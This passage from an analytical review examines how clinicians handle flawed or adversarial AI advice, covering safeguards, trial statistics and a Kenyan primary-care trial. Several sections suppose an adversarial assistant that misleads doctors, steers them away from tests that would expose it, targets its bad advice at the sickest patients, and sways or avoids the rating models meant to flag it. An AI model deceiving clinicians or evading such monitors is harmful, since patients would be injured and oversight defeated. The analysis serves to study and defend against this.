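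The errors may also have been easier to handle because nobody had designed them to mislead. The AI's objective was to find the treatment with the lowest risk of death, so its errors may have been closer to sensible care than planted mistakes or advice from an AI with a harmful objective would be. This too is conjecture, and the CORA study gives a reason to doubt it, since physicians abandoned 17 of 48 right answers because of CORA's errors, which were also unintended.

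The difficulty of the cases could have either reduced or increased the harm from bad advice. Unaided physicians made the optimal choice less than half the time, which left fewer good decisions to spoil and more mistakes that they could correct on a second look. But Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI as tasks become more complex. Most of the sepsis physicians rated themselves as experts, which may have made them more willing to depart from the recommendation, but the experiment did not test this.

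Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning correct, slightly wrong or badly wrong recommendations to the same sepsis cases. Some physicians would choose from the full grid and others from only two treatments, with an unaided group for each. If badly wrong advice did little harm on the full grid but a lot with only two choices, the freedom to compromise would probably explain the difference.

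## Whether experience, training and warnings protect clinicians

Hospitals often count on the clinician in charge to stop bad AI advice. To do that, she has to know enough to judge the advice, check it, notice the fault and act on it. If she fails at any step, the advice usually reaches the patient, though she may still reject it for an unrelated reason.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors from the 44-physician trial. The patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electromyogram (a test of muscle activity) that the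 physicians had never been given.

| Step | What the physician has to do here | Safeguard meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Recognise that the antibodies and eyelids point to myasthenia gravis | Medical experience |
| Check | Compare the AI's argument with the case notes | Training in how AI fails; responsibility for the result |
| Notice | See that the notes contain no electromyogram | A warning on the individual answer |
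| Act | Diagnose myasthenia gravis despite the AI | Experience; responsibility for the result |

A safeguard achieves little if it strengthens a step that rarely fails. Suppose 90% of physicians know enough, half of those check the AI's advice, 80% of those who check notice the fault, and 90% of those who notice act on it. They would stop 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 32% of the bad advice. Perfect knowledge would raise this to only 36%, whereas getting 80% to check would raise it to 52%.

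### Experience

The best-known evidence on experience is the mammography experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, which Sánchez reviews. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on a standard scale. They rated about 80% correctly when the AI's suggestions were correct. On the 12 mammograms where each radiologist got a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience clearly helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

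Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria are met. Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two of them with the software. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The percentages conceal how few decisions there were:

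| Correct decisions | Software right | Software wrong | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 22 |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 13 of 20 |

Leroy and colleagues conclude that trainees are especially prone to accept wrong suggestions, and their test for this pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.031). But clinicians made only ten decisions with a wrong suggestion (the table's middle column), and these concerned only two children. Four of the ten decisions were correct, and trainees made none of those four. That would happen 7% of the time if the correct answers were distributed at random among the ten decisions. The table also doesn't show much benefit from correct suggestions, since clinicians were right slightly more often without the software (28 of 42) than with a correct suggestion (20 of 32).

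The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one of the two children's notes stating that the child had autism. The software suggested the opposite, and four of the six clinicians who used it gave the wrong answer, compared with three of six without it. Some may have failed to check the notes carefully and missed the sentence. The study asked whether the child needed a referral, so others may have read the sentence and thought that a child who already had a diagnosis needed no referral.

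Clinicians were also about as confident when the software was wrong (1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) as when it was right (1.31), so their confidence would not have helped a colleague spot the software's errors.

Experience may protect clinicians least on subtle cases, which are the ones hospitals buy AI to help with. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points with AI on subtle cases of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Specialists who need that much help would struggle to notice when the AI misses a subtle case. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify.

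*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. If the lower trust reflected real doubts, those doubts often didn't stop participants from accepting wrong recommendations. Barrit and colleagues likewise found no clear evidence that experience protected against adversarial AI.

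### Training and forming an opinion first

All 44 physicians in the trial of planted errors had taken a course on AI. Bihorac points out that the trial therefore cannot show how much the course helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has the same limitation because it required everyone to have at least ten hours of such training. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to give it to a randomly chosen half of the physicians and then test all the physicians with both sound and flawed advice.

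Bihorac also describes a randomised study of medical knowledge, rather than knowledge of AI, among fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request, and another asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with reasoning prompts alone solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The way students learn with AI may affect whether they can later judge its advice. The evidence is thin, because the test was a single case and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students.

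Another common recommendation is that clinicians form their own opinion before consulting the AI. In an experiment that Bihorac cites, 48 physicians assessed recorded heart sounds with advice from an AI that became progressively less reliable. Giving their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. One possible reason is that committing to an answer early makes people resist both good and bad advice, as seemed to happen with the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues.

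### A traffic light on each answer

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested a warning about individual answers in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic expectation of it, and a numerical accuracy rating for each answer, with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

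Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the cues helped overall, though the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The abstract gives one score for all six cases, altered and unaltered, so it does not show whether the cues reduced acceptance of incorrect recommendations, which was the registered question.

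Different effects could produce the same average gain of 7.6 points. If the cues made no difference in the three unaltered cases, they raised scores by 15.2 points in the altered ones. If they made physicians doubt sound advice and lowered scores by 5 points in each unaltered case, the gain in the altered cases was 20.2 points. If a green light also encouraged physicians to use good advice, scores may have risen by 7.6 points in both kinds of case.

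It is also unclear why the cues worked. The light showed physicians how three other models had assessed the answer, so it served as a second opinion as well as a warning. But any coloured light might have made them more careful, as random predictions perhaps did in the sepsis study by Gao and colleagues. A group with randomly coloured lights would separate the effect of the information from that of the extra caution. Two further groups, each with only one cue, would show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

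### What a general warning costs

A simpler warning would tell clinicians that the AI makes mistakes, but not where. If this makes them trust every answer less, they lose some of the benefit of good advice.

In the CORA study, physicians switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one in 110 decisions and from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17. If a general warning had halved both kinds of switch, it would have done more harm than good, preventing about 55 helpful switches and 8 harmful ones. With the worse AI imagined earlier, which prompted 31 helpful switches and 61 harmful ones, the same warning would have helped overall, preventing about 30 harmful switches and 15 helpful ones.

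A trial that tested this warning only on wrong advice would have found it useful in both situations. Researchers therefore need to test a safeguard on both right and wrong advice and report the results separately. In signal detection theory, a general warning mainly changes how readily a doctor objects, while a good signal on each answer helps her tell right advice from wrong.

### Whether the signal would survive an adversarial AI

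No one has tested whether a traffic light based on other models would work against an adversarial AI. The trial by Qazi and colleagues used only planted errors.

There is some reason for optimism, because the models that rate the answer do not have to take part in the conversation. If they are given only the case and the final recommendation, the assistant's arguments to the physician cannot influence them. But if they are also given its reasoning, it might sway them, as a simulated clinician's misleading reasoning swayed the models tested by Lopez and colleagues. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* likewise warns that an authoritative statement may lead a model to a wrong answer. The rating models might also miss the same errors as the assistant, or whoever tampered with the assistant might be able to tamper with them too.

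A signal that misses most bad advice could be worse than none, because a green light gives the physician a reason not to check. For example, a physician might catch 40% of bad answers without a signal. With one, she might catch 90% of the bad answers that get a red light and 20% of those that get a green light. If the light turns red for 80% of bad answers, she catches 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76% of them. If an adversarial AI makes the light turn red for only 20% of bad answers, she catches 34%, fewer than without the signal. With these figures, the signal does harm if it flags fewer than about 29% of bad answers.

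Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment by Barrit and colleagues with and without the signal, for both the aligned and the adversarial version. They should include the aligned version because a light that often turned red for good advice would lead physicians to reject that advice.

### Who is responsible

Holding clinicians responsible for the result is another way to get them to check advice. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups. The physicians diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if the advice differed from it. The groups differed in what they read about how responsibility is divided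 between physicians and the AI's developers.

| Group | Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No statement | 59.2% | |
| Full | Physician bears all of it | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal | Physician and developers share it equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Dynamic | Reminder of accountability when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

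Full responsibility made no visible difference, though the interval includes a benefit or harm of almost 9 points. Being told of that responsibility by a sentence on a screen is also a much weaker threat than a lawsuit. The reminder at the moment of disagreement improved accuracy, and Liu and Wu suggest building such reminders into clinical software.

It is unclear, however, why the dynamic group did better. The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the control group. These two groups' first diagnoses were similarly accurate, but their final ones differed by 22 points, so the dynamic group must have made better changes. Physicians in this group may have accepted more good advice, resisted more bad advice or done both, but Liu and Wu do not separate the results by whether GPT-5.2 was right or wrong. The reminder protects against a misleading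 AI only if it helped physicians resist bad advice. It also cannot help a physician whose first diagnosis matches the AI's wrong one, because only a disagreement triggers it.

Liu and Wu also report that the dynamic group's confidence matched its accuracy best, with an average gap of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They probably compared each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy, because a gap that small case by case would require almost complete confidence in every right diagnosis and almost none in every wrong one. By that measure, a physician who felt 70% sure of all ten diagnoses and got seven right would have a perfect score, even if she had no idea which three were wrong.

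Legal responsibility for harm caused by AI remains in dispute. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI they used as intended injures patients. The AMA also wants hospitals and insurers that require a particular product to be held responsible for its harmful errors. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Michelle Mello, who asks whether it is fair to blame a physician for trusting an AI that was right the last 20 times. A long run of good answers gives a physician a sensible reason to stop checking, which makes physician review a less reliable safeguard.

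### Whether physician review lowers accuracy

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that physicians who review AI decisions may make care worse. They claim that AI alone beats a human working with AI when the AI is "consistently superior" to humans alone (quoted in Medical Economics). They also argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. If so, physicians will overrule more right answers than wrong ones.

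In general, review raises accuracy only if

(share of AI answers that are wrong × share of these the physician corrects) > (share that are right × share of these she gets wrong)

In the CORA study, physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (34%) and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). Accepting all of CORA's answers would therefore have produced 36 more right answers. At those rates, the physicians' involvement would have raised accuracy only if CORA had been right less than about 76% of the time.

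Much of the essay's other evidence is less direct. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which collaboration improved results when humans were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. It also reports that in the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%. But those physicians typed their own questions and used the replies as they liked, so the trial did not test what happens when a physician reviews a finished answer.

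In a reply to a critic, published by Wachter (2026) in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and made worse recommendations than the AI, even though they had access to its recommendations. This answers the objection that AI does well only on tidy written cases. It doesn't prove that physicians overruled good advice, because some may not have read it.

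John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies in the essay were simulations rather than blinded trials, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Two of the essay's four writers also have commercial interests, since one runs an AI clinic company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. On the other hand, the studies mostly used models that stronger ones have since superseded, so the essay's condition is probably easier to meet now.

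Other replies concern the role of physicians. "Is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" Whyte asked in an interview with Owens (2026) for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an argument by the physicians Parsons and Rodman that AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome of a treatment, however accurate it becomes. This is a reason to have a person answer for the decision, but it isn't evidence that the person's review makes the decision more accurate. The physicians whom Liu and Wu made fully responsible did no better than the control group.

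In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, recalls intensive care patients whose scans and scores showed no change but who she sensed were not right. She says that acting on her instinct changed the outcome each time. An AI given only the scans and scores would have missed what she noticed. But memories of successes can't show how often such instincts are wrong, which a trial could measure.

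The essay's condition also fails when the AI is adversarial, because an AI with a harmful goal is not consistently superior to physicians. Physicians in the experiment by Barrit and colleagues still avoided the harmful option about half the time. Physician review may therefore lower accuracy slightly when an AI works well but prevent a great deal of harm if it goes badly wrong.

A hospital might keep more of both benefits by having physicians review only the answers that a signal flags. Suppose a signal had flagged 80% of CORA's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and physicians had corrected flagged wrong answers and changed flagged right answers to wrong ones at the same rates as before. They would have corrected about 25 answers and made about 13 wrong, for an accuracy of 89%, compared with 87.5% for CORA alone and 82.6% when physicians decided every case. But physicians would not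 review an adversarial AI's answers if it could keep them from being flagged.

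## Decision quality and what a trial difference means for patients

Decision quality is how good the choice was, given what the clinician could have known at the time. Trials often measure something related instead, and misleading advice can affect one measure more than another.

| Measure | What it records | A good result for the man with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | Whether the doctor named the right condition | She suspects a heart attack |
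| Reasoning score | Whether she gave the right evidence for and against each possibility | She cites the change on his ECG |
| Decision quality | Whether she chose the best available action | She sends him to the emergency department |
| Patient outcome | What happened to him | He survives without lasting damage |

A doctor might suspect that a man is having a heart attack but let the AI assistant persuade her that he can wait a week. If she sends him home and he turns out to have only strained a muscle, she was lucky, but her decision was still bad because she could not have known that. If 100 doctors did the same with similar patients, some of the patients would probably die.

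### How researchers score a decision

When experts choose the right option before a trial, a good plan they did not list gets no credit. Blinded assessors can instead score free-text answers with a rubric, but a physician who omits one supporting finding loses marks even if her patient would get the same treatment. The 14-point drop in the Pakistani trial therefore does not mean that 14 more patients in 100 would have been treated wrongly.

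Researchers can also grade the harm of each error. Suppose that, for every 100 patients, one assistant leads doctors to order ten unnecessary blood tests and another leads them to send home two patients with heart attacks. If every error counts the same, the second assistant looks better. If experts give an unnecessary test 1 point of harm and a missed heart attack 50, the totals are 10 and 100, and the first looks better. Experts will disagree about the points, so they should settle them before anyone sees the results.

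An experiment in pathology shows how much the choice of score can matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. By that standard, the experts followed the AI from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times. But their estimates were closer to the true percentage on average with the AI. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. For a patient whose doctor is deciding whether to order the DNA test, whether the estimate is on the right side of 25% matters more than the average error.

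### When the experts disagree or are wrong

If the experts' mistakes have nothing to do with the advice, they make its effect look smaller. Suppose experts are wrong about a fraction e of yes-or-no cases, and a group of doctors is truly right in a fraction a of them. If the doctors' mistakes are independent of the experts', the group's measured accuracy is

(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a

The measured difference between two groups is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of cases experts get wrong. If e is 5%, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 18.

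The error is more serious when the AI is right and the experts are wrong, because the trial counts doctors who took good advice as misled. Festor and colleagues discuss this objection to their simulation. Nobody knows the best doses of fluid and vasopressor for each patient with sepsis. An AI that improved on current care would have to recommend doses that most doctors would not choose, and these could count as unsafe under a standard based on current practice.

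The investigators made the unsafe doses so extreme that most specialists would reject them. The doctors who checked the safety ratings beforehand mostly agreed with the ratings. But according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, those doctors came from a critical care research group at the investigators' own institution, so they may have shared local habits.

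For disputed cases, researchers can at least report how closely the experts agreed. If an AI seems harmful only where a five-person panel split three to two, the trial may have measured little more than disagreement with the majority. The evidence of harm is much stronger if the AI also leads doctors to options that all five experts rejected.

### How often the AI has to be wrong to do net harm

A trial may show how much correct advice helps and wrong advice hurts, but the overall effect in practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose correct advice raises the share of right decisions by b points, wrong advice lowers it by h points, and the AI is wrong in a fraction p of cases. The net effect is

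(1 − p)b − ph

This is zero when p = b / (b + h), the break-even error rate. Above that rate, doctors do worse with the AI than without it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both kinds of advice. The study recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant got three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21, and judged whether each showed an injury or other abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI, followed by its yes-or-no diagnosis and percentage confidence. The AI had done well on laboratory test images but did poorly on the study's examinations.

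| | Change after correct advice | Change after wrong advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points | 74% |
| Students | +13.0 | −9.6 | 58% |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 | −4.3 | 77% |

For all participants, the calculation is 13.4 / (13.4 + 4.8) = 0.74. According to the paper's text, the AI was correct on 12 of 21 examinations, but the counts in its statistical tests imply 13. If 13 is right, the AI was wrong on 38% of examinations, and the formula gives net gains of 4.4 points for students and 7.5 for qualified radiographers, the same figures Rainey and colleagues report.

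The break-even rates are probably too high, however. Participants gave their first answers one image at a time and their final answers after seeing every view of the limb, which could have improved their accuracy without any AI. If the extra views added 4 points in every case, correct advice raised accuracy by 9.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 8.8, so the break-even rate for all participants falls to 52%.

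The 4.8-point loss is also uncertain. It is close to the qualified radiographers' loss of 4.3 points, although students made 53 of the 92 final decisions after wrong advice. Weighting the two groups by their number of decisions gives a loss of about 7.4 points and a break-even rate of about 65%. The study averages accuracy by examination, which may explain part of the difference. With only 92 decisions, the margin of error for final accuracy alone is about 10 points.

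The participants' unaided accuracy was low too, at 49% on the examinations that the AI got right and 62% on those it got wrong. Many used their own phones instead of a diagnostic screen. Their low accuracy left a lot of room for correct advice to help. A specialist who gained only 5 points from correct advice and lost 10 from incorrect advice would break even if the AI were wrong on 33% of examinations.

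### Why break-even is not a safe error rate

An AI at the break-even rate is of no use, since doctors would decide equally well without it. In a yes-or-no task, if an AI were wrong 74% of the time, someone who always did the opposite of what it advised would be right 74% of the time.

The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. After seeing the AI's output, students became 10.1 percentage points more accurate on normal examinations but 3.4 points less accurate on abnormal ones. Nine of the 21 examinations were abnormal, so in 100 examinations with the same mix, students would raise about 5.8 fewer false alarms and miss about 1.5 more abnormalities. If a missed abnormality does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, the AI made the students' decisions worse overall, even though its error rate of 38% was below their break-even rate of 58%.

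The formula can also account for severity. If the average harm from a decision spoiled by wrong advice is s times the average benefit from one saved by correct advice, the break-even rate becomes b / (b + sh). For s = 10, it drops from 74% to 22% for all participants and from 58% to 12% for students.

Another assumption is that people rely on the AI to the same degree however often it is wrong. In the radiography study, students' average trust fell from 4.1 out of 5 at the start to 3.4 at the end, and qualified radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2. Participants might have begun to ignore an AI that was wrong three-quarters of the time, which would have reduced both b and h. If it had been wrong only once in 100 cases, they might have stopped checking it, and h could have been much larger than 4.8. The measured values apply best to an AI that is wrong about as often as the one in the study.

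Finally, the formula assumes that the cases with wrong advice are like those in the trial, but an adversary can choose which cases get wrong advice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, and an assistant gives good advice about the other 990 but tells doctors to send those 10 home. Its error rate is 1%, and with the radiography figures the formula gives a net gain of 13.2 points, even though the assistant gave bad advice about every patient who urgently needed help.

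### From written cases to the bedside

Time pressure might make clinicians rely more on advice. Rosbach and colleagues tested this by giving the pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI led them from a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments (7%) both with and without the countdown. But these wrong answers were further from the truth with the countdown, by 27.8 percentage points on average instead of 19.4. With only 19 errors in each condition, that difference could be chance. Across all assessments, the experts relied significantly more on the AI under time pressure, which is stronger evidence of an effect. However, a countdown doesn't closely reproduce conditions on a ward, where interruptions and other patients compete for a doctor's attention.

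Colleagues can improve or worsen a physician's decision. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, the nurse talked two physicians into an unsafe dose, but physicians asked for a senior or second opinion more often after seeing unsafe advice (57% of cases) than before seeing any advice (40%). Junior physicians asked more often than senior physicians (70% against 28%), and the two groups stopped or escalated about the same number of unsafe recommendations. This suggests that a senior colleague could make up for inexperience, but no senior colleague gave an opinion in the experiment, so it could not show how often one would have caught the mistake.

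Further tests should usually protect patients. A real doctor could repeat the man's ECG or order a blood test for heart damage, and the result might contradict the assistant. In intensive care, physicians normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the dose to reach it. A badly wrong dose might therefore soon show on the monitor, but the simulation allowed only one decision per patient and no follow-up. An adversarial assistant might talk a doctor out of ordering the test that would expose it. None of the trials described so far measured either effect by letting physicians order a test and wait for the result.

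Fear of a lawsuit could push doctors towards the AI's advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments with mock jurors on two invented cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality on a scan, a brain bleed in one and a lung cancer in the other. When an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or when they were told how often the AI was wrong. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also cite American evidence that lay jurors more often hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation.

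The effect of this pressure on patients would depend on the kind of error. If an AI wrongly flags a tumour, a worried radiologist may order an unnecessary scan. If the AI misses a real tumour, a radiologist who also misses it may have some legal protection because the AI agreed. The pressure may also depend on how the hospital uses the AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors' view of a physician's liability changed with how the AI fitted into the physician's work.

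These experiments measured jurors' opinions and did not test how doctors behave. Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher of the study of missed abnormalities, told Medicine@Brown (2025) that its participants were "only everyday people". The closest test on doctors is the trial by Liu and Wu, in which a statement of full responsibility made no visible difference.

The stakes for the patient are harder to study than the other differences between these trials and clinical practice, because researchers cannot ethically give clinicians deliberately bad advice about real patients. They can still test an AI that they expect to help.

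### A trial with real patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool based on the language model GPT-4o. The tool reads the officer's notes during the visit, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and shows a green, yellow or red signal for the severity of any problem it finds.

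The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the AI. Two family physicians then judged each reported event from a summary that did not identify the patient's group.

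There was no clear difference in treatment failure with and without AI support, before or after adjustment for differences between officers and clinics. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI support (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the AI, at 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The reversal is possible because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI support and 401 without, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. In an invented example, an AI cuts failures by a quarter at two clinics, from 4% to 3% at the first and from 1% to 0.75% at the second. If the first clinic has 1,000 patients with the AI and 400 without, and the second has 400 with and 1,000 without, the combined failure rate is 2.4% with the AI and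 1.9% without it.

A panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of the officers' notes higher in the AI group, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. The reviewers did not know whether the officer had used AI, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to the same network's clinics found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, as Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports.

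The notes may have improved more than the care did, which could explain why better notes didn't come with clearly better outcomes. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a reviewer might have been rating a plan that the AI had written. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics or whether officers prescribed malaria drugs incorrectly. But these comparisons were imprecise, and only 59 patients in the whole trial got a malaria drug.

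Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so giving more of them the right treatment prevents few failures. Suppose the AI gets the right treatment to 10 more patients in 100, and one in 50 of those would otherwise have had a treatment failure. The failure rate then falls by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, from 2.0% to 1.8%. A trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, or 110,000 with the researchers' allowance for clustering. They had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that gives advice.

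Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which AI Consult prompted a clinical officer to listen to an infant's heart again, and she heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If he had, he might well have seemed fine 14 days later, and the trial's main outcome would not have captured the difference. One story can't show how often the tool does this, but a longer trial could look for such benefits.

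The trial is also rare in showing how clinicians respond to AI advice about real patients. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. If clinicians at work generally follow advice less closely than volunteers do, experiments with written cases exaggerate both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. But officers may have known things that were not in the notes, such as that a patient could not afford a test, and nobody gave volunteers the same cases for comparison.

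Independent reviewers attributed none of the hospitalisations or deaths to the tool, and Agweyu and colleagues call it safe. They also caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm, and that finding no difference does not prove that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

The effect of a misleading AI on patients likewise depends on how often a bad decision injures someone. In the invented trial at the start, adversarial AI led an extra 40 doctors in 100 to send the man with chest pain home. If one in ten such patients suffered harm that the emergency department would have prevented, four more patients in every 100 would be harmed. The proportion could be higher among the neurocritical care patients in Barrit and colleagues' cases, because someone with a severe head injury is less likely to recover despite the wrong treatment. In a clinic that mostly sees coughs and fevers,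 an AI could make one treatment decision in ten worse and raise the failure rate only from 2.0% to 2.2%. A trial as large as the Kenyan one would probably not detect that increase.
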